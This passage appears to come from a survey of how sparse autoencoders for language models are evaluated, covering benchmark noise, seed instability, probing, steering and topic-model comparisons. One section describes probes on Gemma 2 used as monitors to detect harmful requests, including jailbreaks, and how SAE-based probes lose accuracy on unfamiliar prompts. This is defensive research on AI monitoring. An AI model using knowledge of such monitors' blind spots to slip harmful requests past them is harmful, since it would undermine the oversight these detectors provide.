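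SAEBench deliberately does not combine its eight scores into one. Someone who wants to read latents and someone who wants to edit a model have different priorities, so any set of weights would be arbitrary. The scores also differ in scale and noise. On one Gemma Scope SAE, for example, sparse probing with five latents averages about 0.85 and TPP with ten latents about 0.025, so TPP would barely affect a plain average of the two. Dividing each score by its spread would give TPP as much influence as probing, even if most of TPP's spread were noise.

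### Interpretability and steering

SAEBench compares scores with one another, but researchers may care more about whether a dictionary is useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering (changing a model's output by pushing its activations in a chosen direction). They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six L0 levels.

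To steer with a latent, the experimenter adds its direction v to the activation:

x_steer = x + α m v

Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest activation, and α sets the strength. If the latent stands for "cake", the model should start to mention cake. A language model then gives the output 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

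steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a model gets no credit for writing fluently about cake if it ignores the question. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tested 100 latents with ten instructions and six strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to compute the score.

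They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

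The relation was much stronger among sparse SAEs:

| Approximate L0 | Correlation (τ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

The average over these six levels was 0.17, with an interval that just includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from L0 affecting both scores. However, most researchers use SAEs with an L0 below 200, where the interpretability score seems to be a better guide than the overall figure suggests. Each row has only 15 SAEs, so the differences between rows are uncertain.

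Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the ones that do. They strengthened one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens changed. Keeping the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The maximum is 2, so steering was still poor. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may exaggerate the gains.

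The October 2025 version of the study, also titled *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), found no clear correlation between interpretability and the percentage by which this selection improved each SAE's steering score (τ = −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07). This result doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs steer better after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its score rises by 100%, compared with 200% for the other. The correlation with percentage gains could therefore be zero or negative even if more interpretable SAEs always steered better.

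According to the published version, the comparison uses the steering score after selection, and the correlation is again near zero. That would be stronger evidence of a gap between interpretability and steering. But the interpretability score is averaged over the whole dictionary, while the steering score covers only the selected latents, so the result doesn't show that easily described latents are no better for steering than those that are hard to describe.

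### How much the scores vary by chance

All these comparisons depend on the scores being reasonably precise. Chanin tested this in two other parts of the audit, which had also checked SCR, TPP and probing on artificial data. In the first, he ran each evaluation five times on the same 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so all the variation in the scores was noise.

The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation. The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs that a researcher can trust after running the test once on each.

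| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
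| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The minimum reliable difference is about 3.93 standard deviations. Both scores in a comparison are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of a single score. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, from the t-distribution, giving 2.78 × √2, or 3.93. If the noise level were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the minimum difference 2.77 standard deviations.

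If a new SAE scores 0.750 on sparse probing with one latent, it beats the SAE in the table, which scores 0.722, by 0.028. The minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so the new SAE may be no better. On sae-probes, the same difference would be seven times that benchmark's minimum. For TPP with ten latents, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

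Automated interpretability does fairly well here because its score is averaged over 1,000 latents, but this test leaves out variation from changing the corpus or the explainer.

The thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. The general pattern was the same in tests on three more, from GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but the noise in a given score could differ by a factor of about two. The thresholds also apply to two particular SAEs, not two designs, because retraining the same design with a new seed would give an SAE with a somewhat different score.

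### Scores during training

In the other part of the audit, Chanin tracked the scores during training, using 28 checkpoints from each of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores for reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved. TPP rose when the test switched off ten or fewer latents, but fell for all four SAEs when it switched off 50 or more. SCR also fell at these high settings, and for both BatchTopK SAEs it fell even at the standard setting of ten latents. For one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or roughly 0.09 over the run.

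These declines alone don't show that the scores are wrong, though Chanin treats them as a clear sign of it because they would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Training lowers the reconstruction error, but the mathematics of absorption shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations better while its latents get worse. A score that falls during training could in principle reflect this problem. The results on artificial data therefore remain the better reason to distrust both scores.

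Chanin also used these checkpoints to measure how well each score separates four clearly different SAEs, dividing the spread between the SAEs by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error and explained variance, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. At a ratio of 1.8, a single checkpoint could easily put two SAEs in the wrong order.

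### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Most new designs are small changes to existing ones, so a benchmark has to detect small differences. For a harder test, Chanin trained 12 SAEs, using three seeds for each of four variants of the Matryoshka design. The variants differed only in how many partial dictionaries, from one to four, had to reconstruct the activation at each training step, in addition to the full dictionary.

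He then divided the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. He counted a score as separating the variants if differences between them accounted for more than 20% of its variation. Pure noise would exceed this limit less than once in 1,000 tries. Only seven scores passed, and they are the first seven in this table.

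| Score | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that ever fire | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
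| Cross-entropy loss | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Chanin calls the first four core reconstruction metrics. One of them, the share of latents that ever fire, doesn't measure reconstruction in the usual sense. The other three compare the rebuilt activation with the original in closely related ways, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. Cross-entropy loss, which loss recovered is based on, did not pass. So reconstruction's advantage applies to scores that compare activations, not to those that measure the effect on the language model's predictions.

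For sparse probing with one latent, the seed affected the score far more than the variant did, and each of the three seeds had a different winner. The same was true of SCR and TPP at ten latents. This doesn't prove that the scores are useless, because three random choices among four variants would all differ about 38% of the time. But a researcher who trained each variant only once would have little reason to trust the winner.

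The scores also agreed much less on similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 among the four clearly different SAEs and 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants. Even sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4 among the variants. Each correlation is based on only four SAEs, so individual values mean little, but the drop in the average is large.

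The four variants may have equally good latents. In that case, a valid score should not separate them, and the lack of agreement would be expected. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real difference that the scores are too noisy to detect. Either way, these benchmarks give little help in choosing among such variants.

Mean squared error ranked the variants in the same order with all three seeds, and the variant with one partial dictionary came first. This is probably because each additional partial dictionary makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Mean squared error measures that loss precisely, but it doesn't measure whether the latents improved enough to justify it.

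This helps explain why reconstruction still appeals to researchers. It is the most repeatable score, takes little compute, and detects small changes that other tests miss. But a repeatable score can rank the wrong dictionary higher every time, as in the absorption example, where more data doesn't change the result. Noise in the alternatives is a good reason to run them on more datasets and seeds, but it doesn't make reconstruction a better measure of concepts.

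### Retraining with a new seed

Retraining the same design with a new seed barely changes reconstruction scores, but it can change the latents a lot. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

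On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and a higher L0 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Many of the latents without a match in the other SAE were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but a single SAE still misses many interpretable ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the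 concepts a model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic. They also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with about 16,000 latents, and reported a consistency of 0.80, measured as the average similarity of matched directions with no minimum. The two results are more compatible than they appear. If 60% of latents have a similarity of 0.98 and the rest have 0.53, the average is 0.80, but at most 60% would count as shared by the rule of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, looked at a different part of the network and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

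Their results also support part of the pessimistic view. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Rare concepts are a large part of what a wide dictionary is supposed to add, so an average over all latents can hide the instability that matters most. Song and colleagues also had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. Pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, but pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged only 4.1, so a moderate similarity often means the two latents respond to different things.

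In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones and were more likely to respond to spelling or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to account for the unstable latents' lower firing rate.

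The individual directions of the unstable latents changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. If several concepts lie in one plane, many pairs of directions can describe that plane equally well, and each run may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but don't claim it explains every unstable latent.

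They also compared designs by reconstruction and stability:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% |

At an L0 of about 60, ReLU reconstructed activations much worse than TopK but was far more stable. Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU more stable, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. One likely reason for the disagreement is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. JumpReLU matched the explained variance of TopK with more stable latents, so good reconstruction doesn't require unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the most stable latents of many runs, and after brief training these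 reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

Measuring stability can reveal a problem that automated interpretability misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across runs, although many had high detection scores. But stable latents are not necessarily correct. ReLU SAEs were the most stable in this comparison, yet they had worse absorption scores in SAEBench than every other design. An L1 penalty that rewards absorption can cause the same error in every run.

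## Practical tasks with known answers, compared with simpler methods

Benchmark scores can rank dictionaries without showing whether any of them is useful. In 2025, several teams tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about (steering), and compared them with simpler methods that need no dictionary. These tasks can be scored without deciding what counts as an interpretable latent. The simpler methods mostly performed better, although later studies narrowed the gap in steering by choosing latents more carefully.

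### Linear probes and SAE probes

A linear probe, as in the absorption tests, learns one direction that reveals some property of a text. The researcher usually records the activation x at the last token of each labeled text. Logistic regression then learns a list of weights w and an offset b for the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training can choose any direction w that fits the labels.

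An SAE probe, the kind used in sparse probing, takes the strengths of a few latents as input instead of x. If one latent already represents the property, the probe has little to learn, so it should need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, logical entailment and places in Manhattan. They used public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

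With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The practitioner picks whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, has the best AUC on validation data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and measured how the test AUC of the chosen method changed. Adding SAE probes can lower it. Suppose the best ordinary method is logistic regression, with a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89. If an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 but a test AUC of 0.86, the practitioner will choose the SAE probe, which lowers the test AUC by 0.03.

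With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This was no surprise, because an ordinary probe needs little help under such conditions. The harder conditions were a fairer test of the idea:

- For scarce data, the training sets had between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- For class imbalance, positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
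- For label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Noisy validation labels can't be trusted to choose a method, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of difficulty. One apparent exception was a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent matched the vote much better than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled ones.

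SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. One task trained the probe to recognize the phrase "living room" in English and tested it in French. The best latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The description was too broad, since the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, but the latent may still correspond to something the model represents, such as the English phrase. Irrelevant latents were not the main problem, because the AUC on the shifted data rose by just 0.024 when a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one.

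### Stronger baselines

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Those probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Switching to the Anthropic method raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the baseline a comparable improvement, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages are rough estimates, since they would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but they show how much the result depends on the effort put into the baseline.

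*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study at OpenAI, came to a more favorable conclusion. Tillman and Mossing probed a version of ChatGPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes beat probes on the raw activations when there was no compute for extra runs of the model. When there is, Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model about the passage first and then probing its raw activations. Their SAE probes worked best with about 1,000 of the dictionary's 512,000 latents, and a probe of that size can be accurate without giving a reader a simple account of what it detects.

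The two sets of results need not conflict. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that such studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they select, and which classifier and baseline they use.

### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that mattered outside interpretability. In a study published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful requests, including those hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

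The training prompts combined known harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen. They expected SAE probes to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because probes that use a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

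A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

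The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless training set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences between the training sets before training the probes. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would probably have relied on some of these differences.

### Probes on reconstructed activations

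An SAE probe could fail because it uses too few latents or because the dictionary has lost something the task requires. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activation x̂. If e is the reconstruction error, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe on x̂ can use the whole dictionary but not the last term. The table gives the loss in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations.

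| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The AUC on unfamiliar prompts falls by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.951, so the probability of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Smith and colleagues call this significantly worse in their summary and slightly worse in their results. For a safety monitor, the first description seems more accurate.

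A reconstruction score could easily miss the loss of information that a task depends on, because it weights directions by their variance. Suppose the direction that reveals harmful intent accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that dropped this direction and reproduced everything else perfectly would have an explained variance of 0.995.

The test doesn't quite prove that the SAE discarded the necessary information. The probe was trained only on familiar prompts, and it may have learned a direction that fails on unfamiliar ones even though the reconstruction contained a better one. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help settle this. In either case, something in the error term helped the original probe generalize, so reconstruction error can matter in practice.

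### DeepMind's decision and later releases

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. They said their own results would not have been enough for this decision, but other teams had found similar problems with probing, steering and unlearning. They still considered SAEs useful in some situations and did not advise everyone to stop working on them. But they recommended that researchers spend much less effort on improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what limits SAEs on practical tasks.

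The team has continued to build SAEs for others to use, and in December 2025 it released a new collection for the Gemma 3 language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a part of the network from its input. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) repeats that fundamental research on such tools has a lower priority. It also says the company hopes researchers will use the collection to audit AI agents and to study jailbreaks and hallucinations.

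The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, which helps them detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. Matryoshka SAEs usually reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately, so this choice is consistent with the team's advice.

### AxBench

Probing tests whether a dictionary helps detect a concept, but researchers also want to use latents for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This choice might favor SAEs, since every concept came from a latent that supposedly represents it.

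A language model wrote 72 texts expressing each concept, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from these 144 texts. The detection test also included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to make the model express the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. The score was the harmonic mean described earlier.

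The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights. The table lists the SAE twice, first with the latent that the concept description came from, then with the latent that best separated the labeled examples.

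| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, original latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the descriptions. Using labels to choose a latent closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means, with the same dictionary. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which often refer to particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the chosen latents, so good detection on this test is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything beyond vocabulary.

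Choosing latents by their detection performance did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the SAE at steering, so supervised methods can also detect well and steer poorly. A direction may separate two sets of texts very well even if later layers don't use it to produce words.

### Better choices of latents

If latents that detect a concept do not necessarily produce it, researchers need another way to choose latents for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that promote certain words in the output. When they strengthened one latent that fired on "primary", the model repeated "school", whereas strengthening a different latent produced fairly natural sentences about hair.

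To find the second kind, they first compute which words a latent's direction would promote if the model converted it directly into a prediction. They then strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much one of those words gains in rank and probability, which they call the output score. Computing it takes one run of the model per latent and no labeled data.

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and removed latents with a low output score. The last three rows of the table are the original AxBench results for other methods.

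| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared in the rerun before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain this. They did not rerun the other methods, so if either explanation is right, comparisons between their scores and the older ones are unreliable.

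The filter also removes concepts from the test. In another of their experiments, a threshold ten times lower already removed about 60% of latents, so the filtered SAE score may cover a fairly small set of concepts, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. A fair comparison would rate every method on the concepts that remain. The result still shows that some latents steer far better than the AxBench average, as Wang and colleagues also found when they selected latents by their effect on the model's predictions.

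### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench with a new way of labeling latents. They took posts that users had tagged by topic from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They dropped tags that had too few posts and dropped latents that had a very low output score, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

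The paper used existing Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, steering with the chosen latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. The paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This doesn't hold for prompting, the simplest baseline, though it does for weaker methods such as difference in means.

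The dictionary itself does not explain the reversal. The SAEs came from the same public collection as those in AxBench. The main experiment used very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, but less sparse SAEs steered about as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they departed from AxBench by tuning the steering strength separately for each latent, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

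Latents chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so the choice of latents clearly mattered. Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly. The new labels also helped. When the judge rated only whether the text expressed the concept, the chosen latents did almost as well as prompting, so their labels described their effects fairly accurately.

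But the evaluation was also easier. Stack Exchange tags are simpler than many of the AxBench concepts, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with its old score, which was measured on other concepts and slightly different layers. Their procedure also keeps only tags that already match a latent, whereas a user may want to steer toward a concept that the dictionary doesn't contain. The same approach did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B with another public set of SAEs.

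The judge missed some clear effects and tolerated some odd ones. When a latent labeled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave no credit for the concept. It also gave full marks for instruction-following to an answer about saying "good evening" in French that ended with a warning about alcohol. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model and doubt that it will replace prompting in products. They value it as a way to check whether a latent's label is right, since a correct label should predict what happens when someone strengthens the latent.

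### What losing to a supervised method shows

A linear probe is trained on labels for the task, but an SAE learns its latents without them, so a probe on a few latents could do worse than a linear probe on the activations even if the dictionary were perfect. Suppose a label such as "harmful intent" depends equally on 100 concepts with perpendicular directions. The best direction for the task is their sum. A probe restricted to 16 latents can reach a cosine similarity of at most √(16/100) = 0.4 with that direction, even if each latent matches a concept's direction exactly. A linear probe on the activations can learn the whole sum if it has enough data.

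Smith and colleagues consider this explanation themselves. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the people labeling the prompts may have defined it differently from how the model represents it. A commenter on their post raised a similar objection and proposed testing dictionaries on predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. A dictionary that captures a concept as the model represents it should have a better chance on that test, because the right answer depends on what the model does rather than on a human label.

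This defense is weaker when the activations certainly contain the labeled concept. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, each label was one of the true directions, yet the best SAEs still fell well short of supervised probes, so at least some of that gap comes from faults in the dictionaries. The test on reconstructed activations also found a loss, and the objection about using too few latents does not apply to it.

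Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is "still a proxy metric" and that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help only a little. Their negative result is strong evidence against routinely replacing linear probes with current SAEs, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong.

### What winning with a few latents shows

A win can be just as hard to interpret, because the test may use only a small part of the dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 latents per forum and layer, so their steering results for one layer cover no more than 550 of 131,000 latents, or about 0.4%. The other 99.6% could be unreadable, redundant or wrong without affecting the score. That may not matter to someone who needs a single good latent, but someone who wants a complete account of what a model represents would learn very little from this test.

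Selecting latents by how well they fit the labels can also make a poor dictionary look good. A researcher with tens of thousands of latents to choose from will often find one that fits, which probably helps to explain why the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues came so close to trained ones on sparse probing. A dictionary's success on a task is more convincing if a random dictionary fails under the same selection procedure.

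Success on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new kind of SAE beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but the improvement was only marginal on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Topic modelers had met the same difficulty. Before 2009, they often judged a model by whether its topic proportions helped with another task, such as retrieving documents or detecting sentiment. Chang and colleagues objected that these tests ignore the topics themselves. A short calculation supports their objection. Suppose we replace a document's list of topic proportions, θ, with Rθ, where R is any invertible matrix. A linear classifier with weights w on the original list makes the same predictions on the new list if its weights become (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The classifier therefore does equally well even if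 each number in the new list is a meaningless mixture of topics.

The same argument applies to a probe that uses every latent in a dictionary. Sparse probes test individual latents better, because if mixing spreads a concept over many latents, a probe that uses only a few can no longer recover it. The problem occurred in the comparison of SPOWV and SPINE, where the less readable word vectors were often more useful.

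### Comparing dictionaries on the same task

A researcher can choose between dictionaries even if none of them beats a linear probe, by giving each the same task, labels and method for selecting latents and seeing which does best. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. Probes with 16 latents were slightly more accurate for newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual designs.

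Several of those designs were introduced with evidence of better reconstruction, so those gains apparently did little for probing. The evidence is indirect, because the analysis used publication dates instead of reconstruction scores, and the newest design, Matryoshka, was not built to reconstruct better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels conclude only that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

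Probing accuracy has its own bias. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary width hardly mattered. Selecting SAEs by probing accuracy alone would therefore tend to favor the least sparse ones, whose latents often score worse on automated interpretability.

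## Exploratory use, where the concepts are not known in advance

Probing and steering tests start with a concept that someone has already named. Many people instead use dictionaries and topic models to discover concepts. For example, a political scientist with 30,000 bills, or a safety team with a million chatbot answers, wants to learn which themes appear in the text. A good test of this use has to check both whether the proposed concepts are right and whether important ones are missing.

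### Topics as a substitute for hand coding

*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) first examined how people use topic models. In a random sample of 50 studies from outside computer science, 94% used a topic model to find categories for people to read, and 64% used the topic proportions to classify documents. These uses resemble content analysis, a manual method in which several researchers read a sample of texts, agree on a list of categories, and then label texts independently to check whether their labels match.

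Content analysts want a coder to give the same answer twice, and they want different coders to agree. Hoyle and colleagues turned both requirements into measurements. For the first, they fitted each kind of model ten times with different settings, matched the topics of every two runs one-to-one and computed

total distance = (1/K) Σ d(topic k in one run, its partner in the other)

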